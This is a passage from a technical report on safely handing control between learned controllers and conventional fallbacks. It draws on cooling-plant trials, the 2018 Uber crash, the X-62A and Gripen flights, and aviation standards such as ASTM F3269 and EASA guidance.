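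Engineers should therefore widen one limit at a time, in small steps, and predict the result before each step. The TCV team predicted the plasma's behaviour at the higher current before running the two pulses, although it published no record of operation without surprises. One pulse stayed largely within the predicted range. The other strayed further from it after a heating beam lost power, but the ramp-down still succeeded. If the plant leaves a range written down beforehand, engineers have a clear reason to restore the old limit and can do so before anything breaks.

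When engineers widen the limits, the new range must still lie within the recoverable set, and they need to test both the learned controller and the fallback across it. If they later retrain the network, retune the fallback or replace a machine in the plant, they should return to the narrow limits first.

### How many successes justify a promotion?

Suppose a learned controller fails in a fraction p of its engagements, and each outcome is independent of the others. The chance that n engagements all succeed is

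(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p is 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 engagements without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 engagements without a failure. If they plan the test to allow for one failure, they need about 470 engagements to show a rate of at most 1%.

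The satellite network succeeded in all 13 turns of the December comparison. Even if those turns had been independent, its true failure rate could be as high as 21%. They were not fully independent, because they took place in two short sessions and most turns in one session were identical.

Dependence can weaken a much larger test in the same way. Suppose engineers engage a cooling controller ten times a day for 30 days. If success depends entirely on the day's weather, all ten engagements that day will have the same result. The 300 successes then count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

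The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 15 of the 300 engagements were on very hot days, the failure rate on such days could be as high as 18%. A test that included no hot days would give no bound for them.

Engineers can also mislead themselves by restarting the count after each failure. If they keep trying without fixing anything, even a poor controller will eventually succeed 300 times in a row. A restart is fair only after a real change to the controller, and the earlier failures should stay on record.

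A retrained network needs a new test record, so a controller that engineers retrain every day, like that of Luo and colleagues, never has more than a day's evidence. Engineers can instead test the retraining procedure as a whole. A long run of successes is then also evidence about the next version, provided that the procedure and the kind of data stay the same.

A wrapper can reduce the number of tests. Suppose at most 1 in 100 engagements leads to a forced fallback, and at most 1 in 100 forced fallbacks fails. Then at most 1 in 10,000 engagements ends in harm, as long as the monitor detects every danger. Engineers can support both bounds with 300 engagements that need no fallback and 300 successful test fallbacks. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 30,000 engagements. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined rate is at least 90%. The test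 fallbacks must start from the kinds of states in which real fallbacks would occur.

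## Why are hand-offs harder to add later than to design in?

A hand-off uses parts of a machine that belong to neither controller, such as the sensors, the computer's schedule and the path that commands take to the actuators. Engineers who expect two controllers can plan these parts from the start. A machine built for one controller often lacks some of them, so adding a second one means changing equipment that already works and that another company may have made.

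### What the machine has to provide

Before a learned and a built-in controller can share a machine safely, the machine and its control system need:

- one point where every command to an actuator arrives, so that a switch can choose between them;
- access to the built-in controller's internal state, so that tracking can keep its memory up to date while it is idle;
- a heartbeat, which is a regular signal that the learned controller is still working;
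- a defined response when the heartbeat stops;
- sensors for the monitor that do not share faults with the learned controller's sensors;
- enough spare computing time to run the monitor and the fallback on schedule;
- written limits that a program can check.

When no single component chooses between competing commands, designers have to settle conflicts pair by pair. Suppose five systems in a car, including the driver's pedal, cruise control and emergency braking, can each command the brakes. They form ten pairs, and each pair needs a rule for which command takes priority. A sixth system adds five more pairs. If all commands pass through one selector, engineers can add the sixth system to its list of priorities and test the selector again. In a car without a selector, they have to build one into the path to the brakes, where a mistake could be fatal.

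Access to the built-in controller's memory varies between industries. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) describes standard industrial control programs whose internal parameters other devices can read and change remotely, within limits that each program sets. Its PID program also includes tracking and bumpless transfer. With a sealed controller, engineers may be able to work out the integral term from the controller's command and the error, but they cannot change it before a hand-off, so they can only smooth the command afterwards.

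A shortage of computing time may also go unnoticed until someone adds a monitor. If a built-in controller runs every 10 milliseconds and takes 7 of them, a monitor that needs 4 milliseconds does not fit. A faster computer would solve this, but engineers would have to retest the built-in controller on the new hardware. A second computer would leave the old one unchanged but add a communication delay, which the switching rule must allow for.

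### Mode shedding

Process plants such as refineries have had part of this interface for many years. A supervising computer often chooses setpoints for many simple control loops, and each loop has to keep its part of the plant running if the computer fails. Engineers therefore choose in advance which mode each loop will fall back to when the computer stops communicating, a practice they call "mode shedding".

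The usual modes differ in who chooses the setpoint and who moves the valve.

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the valve position |
|---|---|---|
| Remote output | None needed | Supervising computer |
| Remote cascade | Supervising computer | The loop |
| Cascade | Another control loop | The loop |
| Automatic | Operator | The loop |
| Manual | None needed | Operator |

Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* covers an industrial instrument with its own PID controller. In remote cascade mode, shedding works as follows:

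1. The computer regularly sends the loop a new setpoint.
2. If no new value arrives within a set time, the loop marks the old one as bad.
3. The loop changes to the mode that engineers chose in advance.
4. Once good values arrive again, the loop either returns to the computer's control or stays where it is, depending on another setting.

The loop stores its actual mode and its target mode separately so that it can return to computer control after shedding. With the "normal return" setting, shedding changes only the actual mode. The target is still computer control, so the loop can return to it automatically. With "no return", shedding changes both modes, and someone has to select computer control again. Engineers choose between these settings when they set up the loop.

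A time limit that is too short can cause unwanted shedding, according to the troubleshooting table in *PID Function Block*, from an industrial manual, while one that is too long leaves the plant following old instructions. If a computer sends a setpoint every five minutes and the loop has to tolerate one lost message, the limit must be longer than ten minutes. If the computer fails just after sending a setpoint, the loop will keep following that setpoint for more than ten minutes.

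A separate heartbeat sent every 10 seconds would reveal the failure within about half a minute. The control calculation itself must send it, because a heartbeat from another program on the same computer can continue after the learned controller has frozen.

The preset mode may also be wrong for the situation. *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), an article in the trade magazine *Control*, describes how a control loop nearly burnt out a refinery heater. During start-up, the measured temperature rose above the instrument's configured range. The loop treated the reading as unreliable, switched to manual mode and held the fuel valve in its last position. Nobody noticed the switch, and the valve supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising.

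Holding the valve was the wrong response because the heater really was too hot. It would have been sensible if a broken sensor had caused the high reading, since cutting the fuel would then have disrupted a heater that was working properly. The setting that would have prevented the change is off by default. According to the article, replacing a 1999 instrument with a 2024 model can introduce this behaviour, and the engineers who understood such settings have often left. Anyone who adds a learned controller to an old plant inherits these settings and should test each one first.

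Mode shedding provides a heartbeat and a defined response to lost contact, but it doesn't check whether the computer's commands are safe, so a learned controller that sends dangerous setpoints on time would never trigger it.

### Two cooling plants prepared for a learned controller

The rest of the interface can take a lot of work too. In the cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, the team had to add a switch to each building management system. The program that turned the learned controller's recommendations into equipment commands also changed several times during the trials, and each change could alter how the plant responded to the learned controller.

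Writing down the limits was harder. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on the learned controller's actions, such as the highest setpoint it could choose, and 24 on measured quantities, such as water temperature. The building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every one in a form that a program could use. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and others chosen by the managers, who could later change the values they had chosen.

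The program could guarantee that no action broke the 59 action constraints, because it could check each action before sending it. It could only predict whether the other 24 constraints would hold, and the managers tolerated small violations of these.

Limits that are each reasonable can together rule out every option. Suppose one rule caps a water setpoint at 44°F and another limits its change to 1°F per step. If someone adds the cap while the setpoint is at 47°F, the next setpoint must be both at most 44°F and at least 46°F. With 59 constraints, there are 1,711 pairs to check for such conflicts, and some conflicts involve three or more constraints.

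At some control steps in the trials, conflicting limits left the learned controller with no permitted action, and control went back to the built-in rules. The team traced these limits and worked with Trane to correct them.

Other errors in the limits did not stop the controller, so they were harder to notice. The team compared the two controllers' decisions, found that the built-in rules sometimes took actions the limits forbade the learned controller to take, and relaxed those limits. Some limits on measured quantities were so tight that both controllers broke them. The built-in rules had never needed a complete list of limits, because their designers had decided what the rules would do. The learned controller searched through many more combinations, so every gap or error in the list mattered.

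### Leaving and regaining control of the cooling

The built-in rules controlled each plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but the building system ignored them until its operator turned on a switch. Control went back to the rules in any of three situations:

- the learned controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount;
- it produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting constraints;
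- DeepMind's team or Trane was uncomfortable with its recommendations and disabled it.

Either organisation could disable the learned controller by hand, but only Trane could turn the switch back on to let it resume. This arrangement suits a retrofit because the people responsible for the old equipment keep the final decision. It also gives them time to look for a cause, and some exits from learned control led the team to faulty data. In a cooling plant, the built-in rules can run for hours while they investigate.

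The old sensors needed work too. The team found missing data, impossible values, readings that jumped or stayed stuck, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Such faults can matter little to fixed rules that use only a few measurements, but the learned controller used 50, which the team chose from 176 available. A checklist from the first building made it much quicker to inspect the second, so part of the work of a retrofit gets faster with practice.

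A learned controller can come to depend on a sensor error. In one chiller, the internal temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The main supply had a limit of 45°F, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F and saved energy without breaking the limit. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have taken the supply 2°F over the limit until the controller adapted.

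Records from the built-in rules were also poor training data. The rules often kept a setting constant, so the records didn't show what changing it would do. Neural networks trained on them often predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, without using the actions. The built-in rules had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, yet the team eventually trained only on the learned controller's data. The learned controller therefore had to run the plant before it could learn to run it well, so the team needed a working hand-off first.

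### What the 9% and 13% savings measure

The savings of about 9% and 13% come from two three-month trials during a season of changing temperatures. The researchers discarded the two hours after each daily hand-over so that conditions left by one controller would not affect the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

Discarding those hours makes the comparison between the controllers fairer, but it also hides any loss caused by the hand-over itself. One constraint prevented chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so a controller taking over could have to keep running a chiller that it would otherwise have turned off. If the learned controller saved nothing in the two hours after taking over, its savings over the whole day would fall from 9% to about 8.3%, and from 13% to about 11.9%. The difference would almost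 disappear in a plant that rarely changed controllers.

The team also tuned the built-in rules while preparing the buildings. Luo and colleagues reasonably infer that savings over an average plant would be larger. But some of that extra saving would come from the tuning, which an owner could do without a learned controller.

### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

Engineers who add a learned controller may also be tempted to disable a safeguard the machine already has. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system.

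The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could detect pedestrians. It worked when a person drove, but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. And the module that operated the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

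The car therefore had no way to choose between brake commands and no independent sensing, both of which a hand-off needs. Volvo and Uber avoided both problems by letting only one system operate at a time. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat as the backup.

The recorded data show what happened in the last seconds.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, but the system classifies her as a vehicle |
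| 5.2–2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The system places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator turns the steering wheel |

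Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second wait because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the wait, the system checked the danger again and gave the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert her. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the system would only slow the car gradually.

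The system waited only if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In runtime assurance terms, it handed control to the operator only after the car had left the states from which the system could recover, and it gave no signal that this had happened.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began, judging by its recorded speeds. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it in roughly 21 metres if the full force came on instantly. But Uber's system could increase braking by only 5 m/s³, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 7 m/s². If braking had begun at once, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the wait alone would have helped little.

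The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one in late 2017.

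### Would the Volvo's own system have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its emergency braking active. In 17, braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The system was specified to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed in the last two seconds. Its specification also gives a maximum speed reduction of 28 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists, but slowing to less than 10 mph required a larger reduction. However, the results have independent support from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. When it recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, a standard XC90 either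 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB's preliminary explanation for the lack of emergency braking was less specific. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted its finding that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." This resembles Uber's reason for its one-second wait, but the final investigation separates the wait from the technical conflicts that kept the Volvo's system off.

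Uber resolved both conflicts before it resumed public-road tests in December 2018. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's emergency braking takes priority in which circumstances. It also removed the wait, let its system brake hard even when it could not prevent a collision, and put two people in each car. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

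The repair took at most nine months, during which Uber also made many other changes, so adding the missing interface was feasible. Before the crash, however, switching off the Volvo's system let the companies start testing sooner, and the drawback was not visible as long as nothing went wrong.

### The X-62A: a wrapper that came first

The X-62A VISTA is an example of an aircraft whose hand-off was ready before a learned controller was added. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test different flight controllers. Its safety system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

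In the late 1990s, engineers showed that this system worked. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the school upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning in 2022 but left the safety trips unchanged. The trips suited a learned controller because their designers had assumed that the experimental controller might do anything.

After a trip, the system steadies the aircraft before handing it over, so the pilot doesn't take control in the middle of a violent manoeuvre. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He also said that every test flight with a learned controller had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

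Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, reports that the project went from installing learned controllers to dogfights against a crewed F-16 in less than a year. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The pilots and engineers built up to this with defensive manoeuvres.

Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Keeping the safety trips fixed probably made this pace possible, since engineers could change the learned controller without redesigning the part that protected the aircraft. But because the software was flight-critical, much of what they changed still needed careful checking.

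The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes an open architecture that accepts controllers from other companies. In February 2026, however, The Aviationist (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin was testing missile-evasion software on the X-62A, still with test pilots on board who could disengage the software.

The X-62A is a converted F-16, so its history shows that it helps to complete the hand-off before the learned controller is installed, not that a machine needs a hand-off from its first day. Its setup is also hard to copy, since few machines have a second seat and a trained test pilot to sit in it.

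### Two more aircraft, with different histories

Saab's Gripen E fighter is a newer example. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an air-combat program trained by the German company Helsing using reinforcement learning, flew a Gripen E against another Gripen. Helsing (2025) reports that Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Defence Leaders' *Helsing AI Takes Flight In Company’s First Autonomous Control* adds that the project took less than six months from conception to flight and that a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

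Saab (2025) presents the flights as proof that engineers can update the Gripen E's software quickly without neglecting safety. The news story *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025) credits the aircraft's avionics architecture for the speed of the integration. An architecture can speed up integration if it keeps flight-critical software separate from the rest, because engineers can then add a program without changing or retesting the flight-critical software.

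This is weaker evidence than the X-62A provides. The main claims come from the companies that built the system, and there is no similar project on another fighter to compare it with. Accounts of the flights also differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two were conducted through a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. If so, the pilot operated the aircraft on the learned controller's instructions during that flight, as in an advisory phase.

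The XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft, is evidence to the contrary. Thomas (2024) reports that separate programmes developed the aircraft and its learned controllers before engineers combined them. The aircraft first flew under learned control in July 2023. The engineers limited the controllers' commands and added automatic trips that disabled the controllers if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. Before the flight, they used a formal hazard analysis to look for unsafe interactions.

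A narrow interface probably made this easier. The learned controllers commanded only roll rate, throttle and acceleration at right angles to the wings. Engineers could limit each of these without understanding how the neural network computed it.

### How strong is the case against retrofits?

Some companies sell the wrapper as an add-on for existing machines. Barten's *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive* describes software that stops an untrusted controller from breaking user-selected limits. A related system developed with NASA has flown on several aircraft since 2010. These are a vendor's slides, but they are consistent with the XQ-58A case. If a machine already accepts commands through a suitable interface, engineers can add the monitor and switch later.

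Retrofits also have an advantage over new designs because their fallback already has a long service record. The building rules in the Trane trials had kept people comfortable for years, and the Volvo's emergency braking was a finished product when Uber's system was still experimental. Engineers who design a machine around a hand-off may also have to write a new fallback, and its faults may appear only in service.

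Designing in a hand-off also requires guessing what kind of learned controller will be added later. An interface for a controller that sends a setpoint every five minutes will not suit one that sends 10,000 voltages a second. If nobody ever adds a learned controller, the owner has paid for sensors, computing time and tests that bring no benefit. Industrial mode shedding has lasted partly because the supervising computer only has to send a number on time.

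None of the cases here compares how much work the two approaches take on the same machine. The plants, budgets and dangers differ too much to answer the question by comparing how long each project took. Published cases are also a biased sample, since companies announce successful flights but rarely announce abandoned retrofits. A fair test would use two similar machines and the same learned controller, prepare only one machine for hand-offs in advance, and count the engineering hours and failures until both could hand over safely, including the work of that advance preparation.

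The claim therefore rests mainly on how the engineering work is done. Changing a finished machine can mean repeating completed tests, and it may require help from a company that has no interest in the project. Uber, for example, could not add a rule for which brake command takes priority in the Volvo without Volvo's help. The difficulty depends on which parts are missing. A process plant with modern control loops may need only a monitor and a list of limits, while a car with no way to choose between brake commands needs a change to its most safety-critical equipment.

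Engineers can tell which case they face before training anything by checking the old machine against the list of what a hand-off needs. If the machine has no safe way to switch between direct commands, the learned controller can choose setpoints or advise an operator instead. If engineers plan to turn off an existing safeguard, they should first show that its replacement works at least as well in every situation the old one covered. Uber's system in Tempe did not meet this standard, because it braked later and less hard than the one it replaced.

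## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

In aviation, engineers have traditionally earned regulatory approval through design-time assurance, which means collecting evidence about each component before it flies. They assign each component a level based on what would happen if its function failed, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this is difficult for machine learning because engineers can trace conventional code back to the requirements it fulfils but cannot do this directly for the details of a trained model.

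A certifier can hold a learned controller to a lighter standard if the monitor, switch and fallback that make up its wrapper meet the strict one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the wrapper must reach the level that the learned controller's job would otherwise require. If that job calls for level A, every part of the wrapper has to meet level A.

### The argument for a lighter standard

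The bargain is sound only if five premises hold:

1. The monitor detects, in time, every way in which the learned controller could endanger the plant.
2. The fallback can keep the plant safe from any state in which it may have to take over.
3. Engineers have developed the monitor, switch and fallback to the strict standard.
4. No fault in the learned controller can disable the wrapper, and no single cause can make both fail.
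5. The operator uses the learned controller only where engineers have shown that the monitor and fallback work.

If they do, a failure of the learned controller cannot cause an accident unless the wrapper also fails, so the certifier can accept less evidence about the learned controller.

The accident rate depends heavily on whether the two sides fail independently. Suppose the learned controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours and the wrapper fails to deal with one danger in a million. If these failures are independent, an accident happens once in a billion hours, the rate that commercial aviation treats as extremely improbable. But if one danger in 1,000 has a cause that also defeats the wrapper, such as ice on a sensor that both use, an accident happens about once in a million hours, and better wrapper software would hardly change that rate.

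Engineers can show some of this independence by inspecting the design, for example by checking that the two sides use separate memory and power supplies. Shared assumptions are harder to find, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 showed.

The hardest premise to show is probably that the monitor detects every danger. Engineers can analyse a fallback over a defined set of states, and they can test whether a faulty program can overwrite the monitor's memory. But no test can show that a list of hazards is complete. The delivery robot's monitor, for example, had no variable for pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues list several unsolved research problems, including writing adequate specifications, keeping a certification valid as the system changes, and combining test results, proofs and operating data into one argument.

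### ASTM's standard for the wrapper

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, sets out requirements for a wrapper. It is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM lists it as active and offers it as an alternative to design-time assurance.

The standard is not law, so its "shall" statements are mandatory only for those who want to comply with it, and an aviation authority still has to accept the result. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with functions of this kind. A designer complies by turning the standard's general requirements into specific ones for the aircraft and verifying them.

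Several requirements concern the hand-off directly, but the designer has to supply the numbers.

| Part of the hand-off | What the standard requires | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threshold that activates the fallback early enough to stay within safe bounds | Where to put the threshold |
| Timing | A measured account of all delays, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | How much delay the design can tolerate |
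| Transfer | No adverse transients, and exactly one source of commands at all times | How large a jolt counts as adverse |
| Readiness | A fallback command that is available at the moment of selection | How to keep the idle fallback up to date |
| Choice of fallback | A priority scheme if there are several | The order of priority |
| Return | A monitor that can give control back to the learned controller | When, or whether, to give it back |

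The single-source rule seems to conflict with timed blending, in which both controllers contribute to the command. Tracking and conditioned transfer fit the rule better because they prepare the fallback before it becomes the only source.

The standard also defines where the wrapper works, which it calls coverage. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the conditions in which each fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on the conditions in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

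(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

which means all conditions in which at least one fallback and at least one monitor work. The designer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside them.

Suppose a drone's fallback needs 40 metres of height to recover from a dive, and its monitor relies on a laser height sensor that works up to 100 metres. The coverage is then 40 to 100 metres. If engineers add a second monitor that uses air pressure and works from 80 to 3,000 metres, the coverage extends up to 3,000 metres. It still excludes take-off and landing, so the drone needs either another fallback for them or a controller certified in the usual way.

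Bad data from the learned controller could corrupt the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the 2021 edition, report that the working group was still discussing whether the learned controller's output should go straight to the monitor. In the published version, a separate component called the input manager checks the output first. It looks for invalid values and for measurements that contradict one another. The switch still receives the learned controller's command directly.

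The standard requires very little evidence about the learned controller. It recommends, but does not require, that designers avoid using a wrapper to make up for poor design. Once the wrapper is certified, a designer should be able to upgrade the learned controller with few changes to the approval. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional fallback and the pilot as a second one.

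### What EASA and the FAA ask of the learned part

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the learned part as well. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 sets out objectives for the training data, the training process and the finished model. For example, at the higher assurance levels, an applicant should put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The applicant should also verify that the model is stable across all the conditions it is meant for.

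Three objectives are particularly relevant to a hand-off. The system should be able to monitor whether

- its inputs are within the range and distribution for which the learned part's performance is guaranteed;
- its outputs are within their performance limits;
- its confidence in those outputs is high enough.

Checking the inputs can give an earlier warning than checking the plant, because an unfamiliar input shows that the network may be about to fail even if the plant is still far from any limit. The confidence check is weaker evidence if the estimate comes from the network being checked, as in Google's cooling system. The three objectives cover detection but don't specify which controller should take over or how.

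EASA also limits how critical the learned part may be. At first, it will accept only applications whose machine-learning part contains no items at assurance level A or B. It adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

EASA's wording matters because a wrapper is meant to justify a lower assurance level for the learned controller. The wording rules out a reduction inside the machine-learning part, so having two networks there check each other would not justify a lower level. It is not explicit about whether a conventional wrapper outside that part can lower the level of the whole part. If it can, a wrapped network could help perform a level A function. If not, EASA's limit excludes the network from that function, however good the wrapper is. An applicant would have to settle this with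 EASA before designing the system.

None of EASA's documents on machine learning is a binding rule yet. Their status in September 2026 was as follows.

| Document | Published | Learning methods | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Proposal, with EASA's responses to comments still to come |
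| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft, with comments due by 12 August |

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, and in unsupervised learning it looks for patterns in data without answers. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend the proposed rules to reinforcement learning later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* says a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be somewhere else or not involved during the operation (EASA, 2026). A wrapper for such a system could not rely on a pilot as its fallback.

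In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states a principle similar to the bargain. If an aviation organisation independently verifies all of an AI tool's output, the tool may not need to be qualified. But this principle concerns tools, and a wrapper verifies less, because it checks only that the plant will remain recoverable after a command, not that the command is right. EASA also warns that simply placing a person in the loop is not enough. It says authorities should ask how alerts, overrides and training work, and whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

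The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance on machine learning, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says both agencies are still adapting their existing standards, with an emphasis on validating models, transparency and continuous monitoring. FAA staff helped write ASTM's standard, and one of them supplied the example of the autopilot that learns in flight. Their involvement shows interest in the approach, but it doesn't commit the agency to approving an aircraft that uses it.

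### A machine-learning standard that leaves out most learned controllers

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) for developing aviation systems that contain machine learning. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that regulators are expected to recognise the standard, which is not itself law, as a means of compliance, so a company that followed it would satisfy the future rules.

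In the August 2025 draft, the first issue of the standard covered only supervised learning completed before the system enters service, and only up to level C. Engineers must still assess what would happen if the system failed, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C.

Most of the learned controllers described so far would not qualify under the standard's first issue. The networks that controlled the tokamak and the InnoCube satellite were trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The first issue also excludes learning in flight, which rules out NASA's later F-15 networks and the autopilot in ASTM's example. The delivery robot's network learned by imitating a human operator, which is an eligible kind of training, but the standard is for aviation.

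ASTM's standard limits what a learned controller can do to the aircraft, however it was developed. The joint committee's standard covers how engineers develop the model, so it would provide evidence about the learned controller itself, which needs less evidence than the wrapper under ASTM's approach. Until the second issue of the committee's standard appears, a company with a controller trained by reinforcement learning can use ASTM's standard for the wrapper but has no equivalent for the controller inside it.

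The publication date is also uncertain. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. A EUROCAE work programme gave 31 December 2026 as the target date for ED-324. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the SAE standard as forthcoming.

### A hand-off decided before the flight

One way to avoid relying on a live monitor is to find all of the network's errors in advance. Christensen and colleagues do this for two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A table gives the correct advice for every combination of positions, headings and other quantities on a grid, but the table for the full system needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

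They train a neural network to reproduce the table, compare the two at every point on the grid and store the correct answer in a small table wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if there is no entry. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the points. The network and corrections together took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table in one system and over ten times less in the other.

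This gives a certifier much stronger evidence than a normal wrapper, because engineers know exactly when the network will fail. But the guarantee covers only points on the grid. An earlier version of the method covered the regions between points, though only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of time to closest approach. The tables for the full systems may be up to 10,000 times larger than those tested.

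The method also requires a table of correct answers. A network that copies a table can save memory, but its advice cannot be better than the table's. No such table exists for a learned controller that is meant to outperform the existing one. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods, including formal proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the design, that found none sufficient at every level of criticality.

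### When the fallback can stop the machine

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety in general, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. IEC 60601-1-10 and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration cover medical devices that automatically control a bodily function.

The evidence a fallback needs depends heavily on whether the plant can be stopped safely. ASTM allows for both cases by letting a fallback be either "fail safe", meaning it brings the system to a safe condition, or "fail functional", meaning it keeps the system working.

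Suppose a fallback breaks down once in 100,000 hours of use. The chance that it breaks down while braking a car for 10 seconds is about 1 in 36 million. The chance that it breaks down while flying an aircraft for three hours to the nearest runway is about 1 in 33,000, which is about 1,000 times higher, so the aircraft's fallback needs stronger evidence or a backup of its own.

An airliner cannot stop safely in the air, whereas a car can stop, a cooling plant can run on its built-in rules for hours, and an artificial pancreas can turn off its pump for a while.

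A small drone may have a safe fallback, depending on where it is. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones in which the monitor keeps the drone inside a permitted area. If the drone leaves, the fallback ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated place. This may destroy the drone, but nobody is underneath. Ending the flight over a city would be dangerous, so approval for this fallback has to include limits on where the drone may fly.

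### Safe but useless

A wrapper that never lets the learned controller act would satisfy every safety requirement. Critics can therefore object that certifying a wrapper shows that a system is safe but not that it is worth having. For example, in one of the four scenarios in ASTM's standard, the fallback takes over and never gives control back. The standard counts this as safe operation, because the system fails only if it leaves its safe bounds.

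In the earlier path-tracking simulations by Jäger and colleagues, the wrapper kept less than 1% of the learned controller's speed advantage over the fallback. Some of that advantage could not have been kept safely, because the learned controller broke the 1-metre limit when it ran alone.

Engineers can specify availability, the share of operating time in which the learned controller has control, and measure it like any other property. In its standard, ASTM recommends that the specification state an acceptable rate of false alarms and that designers prevent frequent switching, but a system can comply without meeting either recommendation.

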